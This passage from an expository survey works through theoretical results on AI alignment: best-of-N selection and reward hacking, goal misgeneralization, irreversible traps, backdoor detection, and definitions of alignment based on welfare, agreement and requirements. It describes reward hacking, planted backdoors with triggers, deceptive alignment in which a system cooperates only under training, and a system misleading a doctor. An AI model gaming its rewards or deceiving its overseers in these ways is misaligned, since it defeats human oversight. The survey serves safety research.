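is enough. The factor *k*² is there because many comparisons have to be right at the same time. Suppose γ is 20 per cent and the learner may fail on 1 per cent of requests. If we allow half of these failures for sets of candidates with no good response, *k* rises from 24 to 27. There are then 351 comparisons, and the other half of the failures must cover them all, so each comparison can be wrong in only about 0.0014 per cent of cases. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each additional unit of alignment dimension adds about 73,000 training requests.

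The proof that a finite dimension is necessary follows that of the no-free-lunch theorem. Take *d* shattered pairs and toss a coin to decide the winner of each. Let the model produce all 2*d* responses with equal overall frequency, so that half of its responses to any request are good. With *m* training requests, the learner sees responses from at most *mk* pairs. If *d* is at least 4*mk*², the candidates for a new request all come from unseen pairs with probability at least 3/4. In that case the learner can only guess, so its average error is at least 3/8. If the dimension is infinite, an adversary can do this for every *m* and *k*. When the dimension is finite, a large gap remains between the two bounds, and the best possible number of requests is unknown.

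The labels remove the ambiguity in this setting, as the laboratory does for the forager. The theorem applies most directly when a program can check the response, as it can for many problems in mathematics and coding. If the labels come from people, "good" means whatever those people approve of, including responses they approve of by mistake. People usually compare two responses instead of labelling each one good or bad, and Hanneke and colleagues leave learning from such comparisons as an open problem.

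### Learning from correct answers alone

Labels for bad responses may not be available. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that sees one correct answer to each training question, although many answers may be correct. Developers usually begin training a language model to follow instructions with data of this kind.

Earlier theories of this kind of learning assumed that the demonstrator's way of answering belongs to a simple class. Joshi and colleagues assume only that the reward function, which determines which answers are correct, belongs to a finite class. This is a weaker assumption, since a simple standard of correctness may allow countless ways of choosing among the correct answers. They show that the usual method, fitting a model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, can fail under this weaker assumption.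 Their method keeps a weight for each candidate reward function, adjusts the weights after each example, and answers according to the weighted total.

| | Hanneke and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data for each training question | several responses, labelled good or bad | one correct answer |
| Class of reward functions | any with finite alignment dimension | finite |
| Task | select from the model's candidates | produce an answer |
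| Examples needed, up to constants and logarithms | *k*²(*d* + ln(1/δ))/ε | ln(number of reward functions)/ε |
| Main assumption beyond the class | correct labels, and a model that sometimes responds well | correct demonstrations |

With a million candidate reward functions and ε = 0.05, the second bound is about 276 examples, ignoring the constant. If the learner may give *k* answers and only one needs to be correct, the logarithm changes from base e to base *k* + 1, which reduces the bound further.

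Correct answers alone do not identify the reward function. A reward function that counts every answer as correct fits all the demonstrations, just as a reward of 0 for everything fits any expert's behavior. The guarantee is possible because the learner only has to find an answer that is correct under the right reward function, not the function itself. But the demonstrations must be correct, because a learner that treated the perverse guest's choices as correct answers would learn to serve tea.

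## From small average error to acceptable behaviour

If a learner has enough correctly labelled examples, a PAC guarantee limits its average error on cases drawn from the same distribution as the training cases. An agent that acts on what it has learned can still do great harm, because its actions change which cases it meets and because a small average error can include a few disastrous mistakes.

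### Optimizing a learned reward

Developers often select among a language model's candidate responses using a *reward model*, which is trained to predict how good each response is. *Best-of-N* selection returns the response with the highest predicted reward out of *N* candidates.

Suppose a question has 10,000 possible answers, and the language model produces them all equally often. 9,999 of them are worth 0.5, and the reward model scores these correctly. The remaining answer is worth 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. The reward model's mean squared error on random answers is only 0.0001.

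| Candidates (*N*) | Chance of returning the worthless answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.495 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.18 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 0.003 |

A longer search makes the result worse, because it looks for high scores and the overrated answer has the highest.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much regret is possible when the reward model's error is small. They write ε² for its mean squared error on the language model's own responses. They measure how far another policy departs from the language model by a coverage number *C*, which is the average, over that policy's responses, of how many times more likely the policy is than the language model to give that response. A policy that always gives the same one of the 10,000 answers has *C* = 10,000.

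For any selection method and any *C* of at least 16 that the language model allows, there is a case in which the method's regret, compared with some policy of coverage number at most *C*, is at least

¼ × ε√*C*.

For ε = 0.01 and *C* = 10,000, that is 0.25. For example, if the reward model scores all 10,000 answers 0.5 but one of them is worth 1, then ε is only 0.005. No method can find the good answer from these scores, so any method has a regret of about 0.5.

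Low error does limit regret if the policies involved stay close to the language model.

1. A policy's average scoring error is the language model's average scoring error with each response reweighted by how much more often the policy gives it.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this reweighted average is at most ε√*C*.
3. Suppose a learned policy scores at least as well as the best policy. It can be truly worse only if the reward model overrates it or underrates the best one. Its regret is therefore at most ε times the sum of the square roots of the two coverage numbers.

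If ε = 0.01 and both coverage numbers are 4, the regret is at most 0.04. If the learned policy's coverage number is instead 10,000, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

Best-of-*N* selection controls this departure only through *N*, which also determines how likely it is to find a good response. Even with the best choice of *N*, its regret can be of order ε^(2/3), while a more cautious method from Huang and colleagues has regret of order ε. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 against 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. The cautious method multiplies each response's probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if this is negative. The user chooses β, and λ is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with β = 0.1, the worthless answer's probability rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, however long the search. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy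 of best-of-*N* selection rose and then fell as *N* grew, but the cautious method's accuracy did not fall.

### Tasks with many steps

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) extends this approach to agents that act over many steps. The paper defines a *proxy* as a reward function that correlates with the true reward in the situations that some ordinary base policy reaches. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

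In one traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars influence many human drivers. The true reward is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. But an agent that optimizes average speed uses its cars to block the motorway's entry ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never move.

Their theorem measures improvements over the base policy in standard deviations. If *r* is the correlation, then

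true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*.

Here χ² is the coverage number minus 1, calculated from how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. If *r* = 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.35 when χ² = 1.44, but could fall by 0.25 when χ² = 4.

This suggests subtracting a penalty for large χ² from the proxy. The table shows median true rewards over five training runs, with the penalty strength that worked best. In the chatbot task, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

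| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks, but it also kept the agent close to the base policy. The agent achieved 84 per cent of the improvement available from training on the true reward in the traffic task, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic task.

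Developers usually penalize changes in the agent's choice of action in each state, which is easier to calculate. This penalty did not help with insulin dosing. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

### When the surroundings change

The distribution can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, as when a forager who learned in a wood moves to a meadow. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a bound for this situation that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. For every rule in the class,

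error in the meadow ≤ error in the wood + divergence + λ.

The divergence is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree in the wood and how often they disagree in the meadow. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the wood and the meadow that a single rule in the class can achieve.

The proof compares the forager's rule with the rule that achieves λ.

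1. The forager's rule is wrong in the meadow only where it disagrees with this ideal rule or the ideal rule is itself wrong.
2. The two rules disagree in the meadow at most as often as in the wood, plus the divergence.
3. In the wood, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding up the errors gives the bound.

The strict and lenient rules for edible mushrooms disagree only about mild, spotted ones. If the wood has none of these and they make up 10 per cent of the mushrooms in the meadow, the divergence is 0.10. As long as one of the rules is right in both places, a forager who makes no mistakes in the wood has an error of at most 10 per cent in the meadow. The error is exactly 10 per cent if the forager chooses the wrong rule.

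The forager can estimate the divergence without a laboratory, since it depends only on which mushrooms grow in each place. Estimating λ requires labels from the meadow. Suppose the same kinds grow in both places in the same proportions, but every label is reversed in the meadow. The divergence is then zero, but λ is 1, because any rule that is right about a mushroom in the wood is wrong about it in the meadow. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a learner with data only from the source cannot guarantee low error on two conflicting target problems, because it has to return the same rule for both.

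### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent in new surroundings remains capable but pursues a goal that its designer did not intend. The agent may instead become incompetent, which is a different failure.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". The paper proves that if at most a fraction ε of training mazes distinguish the two goals, some policy comes within ε of the best possible training reward and still goes to the corner in every maze. This is because the policy can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, and therefore at most ε on average.

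If a mouse always runs to the corner, and one training maze in 1,000 has its cheese elsewhere, the mouse's average loss in training is at most 0.001. Its average loss may still be close to the maximum in a building where the cheese is never in the corner.

The theorem shows that such a policy meets the training standard, but not that training will produce one. Training often produced such a policy in the experiments. With mazes drawn from a fixed distribution, the mouse misgeneralized unless the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10 per cent of them. In a variant where the cheese usually lay on a dish, exceptions in 1 per cent of mazes were enough to prevent misgeneralization.

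The proposed remedy is *minimax regret*, in which an adversary chooses the training mazes where the agent does worst compared with an optimal policy. Since one policy is optimal in every maze, a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret has a regret of at most ε in each maze, however common that maze is after training. In the corner mazes, all the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1 per cent of the original mazes had cheese elsewhere. The strongest, which calculated regret exactly, succeeded in every environment even at 0.001 per cent. But in a more complex task with keys and chests, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret. The theorem also assumes that designers can simulate the distinguishing situations and reward the agent correctly in them.

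Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked what agents do when their training does not determine their behaviour. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and retrained 96 of them on a second goal. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair.

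The agents' choices between two objects were fairly consistent, although training had never required such choices. The Boltzmann model, which gives each object a single score, correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of pairs that had not been used to fit the scores. Shape generally mattered more than colour. After training on the second goal, agents kept some of their preference for features of the first. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

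Brown and Young used a simple model to predict much of this behaviour from an agent's training history, including for kinds of training they had not used to fit the model. Designers may therefore be able to learn how goals generalize by studying many trained agents. They would still have to assume that the next agent resembles the ones studied, and Brown and Young's agents were small networks in toy mazes.

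### Rare disasters

An error rate of 0.001 sounds low, but over a million decisions it means about 1,000 errors. By the finite-class bound for a single rule, a tester who wants to be confident that the rate is below ε, with a chance δ of being misled, needs about

ln(1/δ)/ε

flawless tests. The table uses δ = 0.05.

| Error rate to rule out | Expected errors in a million decisions | Flawless tests needed |
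|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 3 million |
| 1 in 20 million | 0.05 | 60 million |

A tester who allows for one failure needs about 60 per cent more tests. The tests also have to come from the same distribution as the cases that arise in use, which is hardest to arrange for very rare hazards.

Training has the same difficulty, since an average loss gives rare hazards almost no weight. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe two driving models that learn to imitate people. One predicts ordinary driving slightly better, but in a rare hazard it gives a 50 per cent probability to hitting the obstacle. If hazards arise once in 100,000 moments and people always avoid the obstacle, this flaw adds about 0.69 nats to the loss in a hazard but only 0.000007 nats to the average loss. Predicting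 drivers' positions on a wide road better by 0.00001 nats would more than offset it, so the far more dangerous model would have the better score. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose testing each requirement separately, so that better lane positions cannot compensate for collisions.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A learner that acts over time usually has to make mistakes to learn. Ordinary regret bounds allow these mistakes if total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

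No learner can guarantee even this if some mistakes are permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy 2019) gives an example with two actions. In one environment, action *a* gives a reward of 1 per round, but taking action *b* even once leads to a state where the reward is zero forever. In another environment, the actions are swapped. The learner does not know which environment it is in. If it starts with *a* with probability *q*, its expected loss is about a fraction 1 − *q* of all future reward in the first environment and *q* in the second. At least one of these fractions is half or more, so in that environment the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

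Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming there are no such traps, or by dividing time into episodes and not counting the losses that a trap entered in one episode causes in later ones. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for the second kind of bound eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. The forager avoids traps by sending mushrooms to a laboratory instead of tasting them.

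*Delegative reinforcement learning* restores a regret bound by letting the agent hand some decisions to an advisor and watch what happens. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least some fixed chance of taking the best action. The agent knows which states are rewarding and starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true.

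1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after each round and drops hypotheses that have become very improbable.

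In the example, for each action there is a hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it, so the agent delegates the first round. The advisor takes *a*, which eliminates the second environment, and the agent can act alone from then on.

An agent with discount rate γ in effect plans over 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Kosoy proved that the average regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and that the number of delegations is typically of order 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). If the agent plans over 10,000 times as many rounds, the bound on average regret falls by a factor of 10 and the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

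The guarantee still allows a small chance of disaster, since the agent may drop the true hypothesis. The regret bound also grows slightly faster than *N*^(3/2) for *N* hypotheses, so a million hypotheses increase it more than a billionfold, whereas the PAC sample bound for a finite class grows only with the logarithm of *N*. The strongest assumption is that the advisor recognises every trap, even in unfamiliar states that the agent has reached. A human surgeon may come close to this in routine operations, but people have much less experience of the situations that a powerful new system might create.

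### Detecting a planted change

Another approach is to accept that a system may contain a rare fault and try to notice when an input activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* as a game about a *backdoor*, a hidden change that makes a system misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger.

1. An attacker chooses a distribution over inputs and a rule from a class of VC dimension *d*.
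2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second rule from the class. It must give the opposite label on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original rule with a random input or the altered rule with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which it is.

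With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is 1 − Θ(*d*ε) or 1/2, whichever is larger. The symbol Θ means "of exactly this order".

The defender relearns the rule. Suppose *d* = 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 inputs and labels them with the rule it received. Even if the attacker has altered that rule, the chance that the sample contains an input whose label was changed is at most 1/5. If it contains none, a good learner can use the sample to predict the original label of the suspicious input, with an average error of at most *d*/200,000, or 0.5 per cent. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote contradicts the received rule's label. The defender's overall chance of losing is about 1.5 per cent.

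If ε is 1/*d*, the attacker can make detection impossible by using *d* equally common inputs that the class shatters. The attacker labels them by tossing coins and then reverses the trigger's label. The altered labels look just as random as the original ones, so the defender can only guess.

Rare faults are therefore easier to detect in this game, although they are harder to find by testing. A tester has to wait for the trigger, but the defender already has the suspicious input and only needs to judge whether the rule's label for it fits the rest of the rule's behaviour. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

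Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs of training and behaves uncooperatively otherwise. They acknowledge that the analogy is flawed. The theorem depends on a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and altered rules interchangeable. But when training itself produces the deceptive behaviour, nothing selects the trigger at random. Relearning the system's behaviour is also less reassuring then, since a similar learning process produced the fault.

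Christiano and colleagues see more promise in examining how a system reaches its answer. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input. If all inputs are equally likely, an answer that takes 30 tests to reach applies to only about one input in a billion. The defender can therefore detect a planted change in a tree of moderate size by counting the tests. They know of few other examples of this kind, and none for large neural networks.

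## Definitions of alignment with ε and δ

Bounds on reward hacking, traps and backdoors each cover one way a system can go wrong. Some researchers have tried to define alignment as a whole in the style of PAC learning, so that a system counts as aligned if it probably comes close to some standard. The standard can be the welfare of a society, agreement between people and AI systems, or success on a large collection of requirements. Each choice relies on different assumptions and leads to different theorems.

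### The welfare of a society

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, consider an AI system that makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates. Each person has a *utility* for every possible state of society, which measures how satisfied they would be on a bounded scale. A formula combines these utilities into the *social welfare* of the state. The value of a policy is the expected total of future social welfare, where the discount rate γ gives later steps less weight.

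A policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, in any given state, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

future welfare under the policy ≥ future welfare under the best policy − ε.

The δ allows for bad luck in planning, because the policy relies on random simulations and on the opinions of a random sample of citizens.

The choice of formula can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one tax plan would give three people utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another would give each of them 0.6. The first plan scores higher on the ordinary average, by 0.7 to 0.6, but the second scores higher on an egalitarian formula, which equates social welfare with the lowest utility, by 0.6 to 0.3. Which formulas make sense depends on how far we can measure and compare different people's utilities, a philosophical question that Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave open. Their theorems exclude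 the egalitarian formula because a sample of half the population has an even chance of missing the worst-off person.

The system cannot experiment on society to find out what its actions do. It plans with a *world model*, which estimates the probability of every next state for each state and action. The main theorem gives a sufficient condition for a probably approximately aligned policy to exist, which is that the world model is accurate enough for every action in every state. The theorem measures inaccuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *d*, which is zero for a perfect model and infinite for a model that rules out something possible. If utilities have a range of 1, the condition is

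*d* < ε²(1 − γ)⁶/8.

For γ = 0.9, future welfare has a range of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If we tolerate a loss of a tenth of this range (ε = 1), the divergence must be below 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. This limit is so small because errors build up in several stages.

1. A model with divergence *d* misestimates the average of any quantity by at most √(2*d*) times the quantity's range. For future welfare, that is 10√(2*d*) for one step of prediction.
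2. The model can make such an error at every future step. With discounting, the errors add up to at most ten times as much, or 100√(2*d*).
3. The policy picks the action with the highest estimated value. If the model overrates that action and underrates the best one, the policy loses twice the error. These losses also add up over time, which brings the total to 2,000√(2*d*).
4. This total reaches 1 when *d* = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. A smaller divergence leaves some room for the errors that come from sampling.

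The next table keeps ε at a tenth of the range of future welfare. The last column shows the permitted divergence as an error in the estimated probability of a single event whose true probability is 50 per cent.

| Discount rate γ | Approximate planning horizon | Permitted divergence | Permitted error about an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 percentage points |
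| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00025 percentage points |

Estimating a probability of one half to within 0.025 percentage points takes about 15 million observations of the same action in the same state, and a government never faces exactly the same economic conditions twice. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that nobody can measure the divergence exactly without knowing the true probabilities, and they suggest using a cautious estimate.

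Unlike a PAC guarantee, the condition makes no exception for rare cases, because the limit applies to every state and action separately. For γ = 0.9, a model that assigns a probability of one in ten million to an outcome whose true probability is one in a million exceeds the limit by a factor of about eleven.

Even with a perfect world model, the policy would be impractical. The planner simulates a branching tree of futures and asks a sample of citizens for their utilities in the simulated states. The size of the tree does not depend on the number of possible states, which is why Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the policy *computable*. But with two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, their formulas require the planner to look 64 steps ahead and simulate more than 10⁷⁰⁰ outcomes. If welfare is the ordinary average, the planner must also consult about 99 per cent of the people in a country of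 10 million. A better algorithm might need far less simulation and consultation, but it would still need an accurate model.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore also define *safe* policies, which only have to avoid disaster. In any given state, with probability at least 1 − δ, a safe policy takes an action after which the best policy could still be expected to achieve a chosen level of welfare, ω. To make any agent safe, including one whose workings nobody understands, they estimate the value of each action and block those below a threshold that includes a margin for estimation errors.

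This filter can be used with any world model, but a poor model makes it useless. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, and the model may misjudge a 50% probability by 5 percentage points. The margin is then at least 10, which is the entire range of future welfare, so the filter blocks every action and the agent stops. Stopping prevents the agent from causing a disaster, but it does not avert one that is already on its way.

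All these results assume that welfare can be measured. People must be able to judge whole states of society and report how satisfied they would be, and their preferences must never change. The last assumption is a problem for a government, because it can influence what its citizens want. No one can confirm from the reports alone that they are accurate.

### Agreement between people and AI systems

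*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as reaching agreement, without assuming a shared measure of welfare. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each rate, from 0 to 1, how acceptable it would be to send a patient home. The rating depends on the patient's condition, and each knows only some of the facts. They exchange ratings, and each revises its own after seeing the other's.

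In general, there are *N* agents, at least one of them human, and *M* tasks, such as being helpful or protecting privacy. Each task has up to *D* possible states and a function that rates every state from 0 to 1. Each agent has a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the states before it learns anything about the case. The agents reach *⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement* if, for every task and every pair of agents,

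Pr[their expected ratings differ by at most ε] > 1 − δ.

The definition builds on a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If honest agents have the same prior and update it correctly, their estimates must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge between them. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson found that two such agents need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to reach approximate agreement.

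1. The doctor announces an expected rating, *a*. The AI system combines this with what it knows and arrives at a rating *b*. Because the two have the same prior, *b* must equal *a* on average, whatever *a* was.
2. The average of *b*² therefore exceeds the average of *a*² by the average of (*b* − *a*)².
3. If the ratings differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this increase is at least δε².
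4. The AI system now announces *b*, and the same reasoning applies to the doctor's next rating. The average square can never exceed 1, so the disagreement cannot last for more than 1/(δε²) messages.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 8,000 messages. It does not depend on the number of states, because the agents can agree on a rating without telling each other most of what they know.

Step 1 is very unlike a human conversation. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice replies that it is 90 per cent. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to average 90 per cent, whereas we might expect a person to move to 10 or 15 per cent out of politeness.

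Nayebi allows the agents to start with different priors, and proves that they can still agree after a number of messages of order

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term accounts for finding a common prior. The second comes from Aaronson's analysis, although Aaronson's own bound grows with 1/δ rather than 1/δ².

1. The agents pass their ratings around the group. As long as they disagree, every round of about *N* messages surprises at least one agent, who can then distinguish between states it could not tell apart before.
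2. An agent can make such a distinction at most *D* − 1 times, because after that it can tell all *D* states apart. For *N* agents, that makes fewer than *ND* distinctions.
3. After at most about *N* × *ND* = *N*²*D* messages per task, what the agents believe is therefore compatible with a common prior.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a bound of order *D* + 1/(ε²δ²) for two agents and one task. The table shows the general formula applied to the doctor and the AI system with ε = δ = 0.05, ignoring constants.

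| Yes-or-no facts about the patient | States (*D*) | Messages to find a common prior | Messages to agree afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 20 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.2 million | 20 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 20 million |

Each additional fact doubles the number of states, so the first term soon dominates. This term does not apply to two agents with a common prior.

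It is less certain that this cost is unavoidable. Nayebi's lower bound for all possible ways of communicating is of order

*MN*² log(1/ε)

bits in the worst case, which does not depend on *D*. To obtain a bound that grows with *D*, Nayebi restricts how the agents communicate. They must find a common prior by satisfying a particular set of equations, and each bit of a message may change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor. The agents then need at least on the order of

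*MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε))

bits in the worst case. Here ν is the distance between their priors, meaning the smallest total change in probabilities that would give them a common one. Nayebi argues that rational agents naturally update in small steps like this. But the theorem leaves open whether a different kind of conversation could avoid the dependence on *D*.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should choose a small set of objectives. The general lower bound supports this only if the number of separate objectives is enormous, such as one for every state. The bound grows in proportion to *M*, so it is a thousand times larger for a thousand objectives than for one, which may be demanding but isn't intractable. It is also a worst-case bound, and agreeing about honesty may well make it easier to agree about privacy.

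Limits on computing time make the guarantees much worse. Nayebi considers agents who estimate each other's expectations by sampling, and whose conversation must be hard to distinguish from one between perfect reasoners. Suppose two such agents share a prior, have one task and set ε = δ = 1/2, so that they may differ by half the scale and fail to get even that close half the time. The upper bound on the number of computing steps then has about 19 trillion digits. This bound is for one protocol, and it does not show that agreement has to take that long.

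Nayebi also proves that, in the worst case, agents using this kind of sampling protocol must draw at least on the order of 1/ν samples before their first message, where ν is the distance between their priors. If the priors differ only about a one-in-a-million condition, the agents need about a million samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, because finite samples miss rare states where the loss is high. He therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety.

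The recommendation is sensible, but the theorem doesn't fully support the inference. Before the agents learn anything about the case, a difference of one in a million between their priors can change their average ratings by at most about one in a million, so they may already agree to within any reasonable ε. Rare disasters are still possible when agents agree in this way, just as they are when the average error is small.

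Nayebi's model assumes rational agents who cooperate and report their ratings honestly. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi justified these assumptions by arguing that we should avoid in practice whatever is inefficient even under ideal conditions. This is a good defence of the lower bounds, since dishonesty would hardly make agreement easier, but it doesn't support the upper bounds, because a system trying to mislead the doctor could announce whatever rating would end the conversation.

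Honest agents can also agree on a bad answer. Aaronson notes that, for his purposes, it doesn't matter whether the agents' estimates match reality. Suppose the doctor knows whether the patient took one drug, the AI system knows whether the patient took another, and there is an even chance that the patient took each drug. Sending the patient home is acceptable if the patient took both drugs or neither. Each agent rates this option 0.5, so they agree perfectly at the start and learn nothing from each other, although their combined knowledge would settle the question.

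*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) identifies a condition that rules this out. If the agents' information has diminishing returns, meaning that each piece is less useful to someone who already has the others, then agents who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. The drug example violates this condition because each fact is useless without the other. Even sharing everything would only bring the agents to the best estimate from their combined information, using ratings that the definition takes as given.

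### A sample of requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed *Aligned-PAC learning* in October 2026. Because developers usually judge a system by several standards at once, the framework addresses whether a system that meets the requirements used in training will also meet others. Both had previously worked with Shammah on a formal definition of alignment. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) argued that a useful definition must distinguish strategic misalignment from other kinds, because otherwise all technology counts as unsafe.

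A requirement, which they call a *proxy*, has three parts: a loss function that measures how badly the system does, a distribution of situations to test it in, and the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how often it rolls through stop signs, as many human drivers do. Another might limit collisions in hazardous situations. The requirements themselves come from a distribution, and the goal is to find a model that minimizes

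Pr[the model's average loss on a random requirement exceeds that requirement's limit].

A model gets no extra credit for exceeding a requirement. The requirements can also give a large weight to hazards that almost never occur on the road. In its more general form, this framework includes ordinary PAC learning as a special case, with a single requirement and the loss as the quantity to minimize.

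The learner first receives a random sample of requirements and then draws random situations for each. With more situations, the learner can better estimate how the model does at stop signs, but it still learns nothing about a requirement missing from the sample.

### Testing on unseen requirements

Suppose developers have trained a model and want to know whether it also meets requirements that were not used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give each requirement a score, which is zero if the model stays within the requirement's limit and the square of the excess if it does not. The *mis-alignment gap* is the average score over all requirements minus the average score over the training requirements.

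Estimating the gap by drawing fresh requirements and testing the model on the same number of situations for each can overestimate it. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.5, exactly at the limit, and every situation gives a loss of 0 or 1. The true score is zero, but the measured loss exceeds the limit in about half of all small samples. With 20 situations, the estimated score averages 1/160, and testing more requirements does not remove this bias. Both the number of requirements and the number of situations per requirement therefore have to grow, and the total number of situations is of order 1/ε³.

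A method with several levels of testing reduces this to order ln(1/δ)/ε². It tests most of the sampled requirements in a few situations each, and only a few requirements in many. In the longer tests, it corrects for bias by comparing the score from the whole sample with the average score from its two halves, which shows how much the bias changes when the sample doubles. These corrections vary less as the samples grow, so a few long tests are enough.

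Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove a matching lower bound. In the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² situations, because estimating the gap can be as hard as telling apart two coins whose biases differ by about ε. The same number of fresh requirements may be necessary even if the exact loss on each is known.

A better rate does not mean a smaller number in practice, as with the optimal PAC learners. The table uses the constants from the proofs, with ε = δ = 0.05.

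| Purpose of the test | Fresh requirements | Situations in total |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap with equal tests | 14,023 | 560,920 |
| Estimate the gap with several levels | about 4.2 million | about 17 million |
| Certify that large violations are uncommon | 120 | 16,680 |

The method with several levels needs fewer situations only when ε is below about 0.0015. An ε of 0.05 is also a weak standard, because the scores are squares. A model could meet every training requirement, exceed the limit by 0.22 on every other requirement, and still have a gap of only 0.05.

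The last row describes a simpler test, the margin certificate. Here ε is the tolerated share of requirements that the model violates by more than a margin γ (not a discount factor). The tester accepts the model only if the model passes on every sampled requirement. For ε = δ = γ = 0.05, the tester needs 120 requirements and 139 situations for each.

1. Suppose the model exceeds the limit on some requirement by more than 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test with 139 situations detects this with probability at least 1/2.
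2. If the model violates more than 5 per cent of requirements this badly, each randomly chosen requirement has at least a 2.5 per cent chance of exposing it.
3. The chance that it passes all 120 tests is then at most 0.975¹²⁰, or about 4.8 per cent, which is below δ.

A good model can fail to get the certificate. A model exactly at the limit on a requirement may fail that test by chance, and with 120 tests there are many opportunities for such a failure. A model that beats every limit by at least 0.17 passes all 120 tests with a probability of at least 96 per cent.

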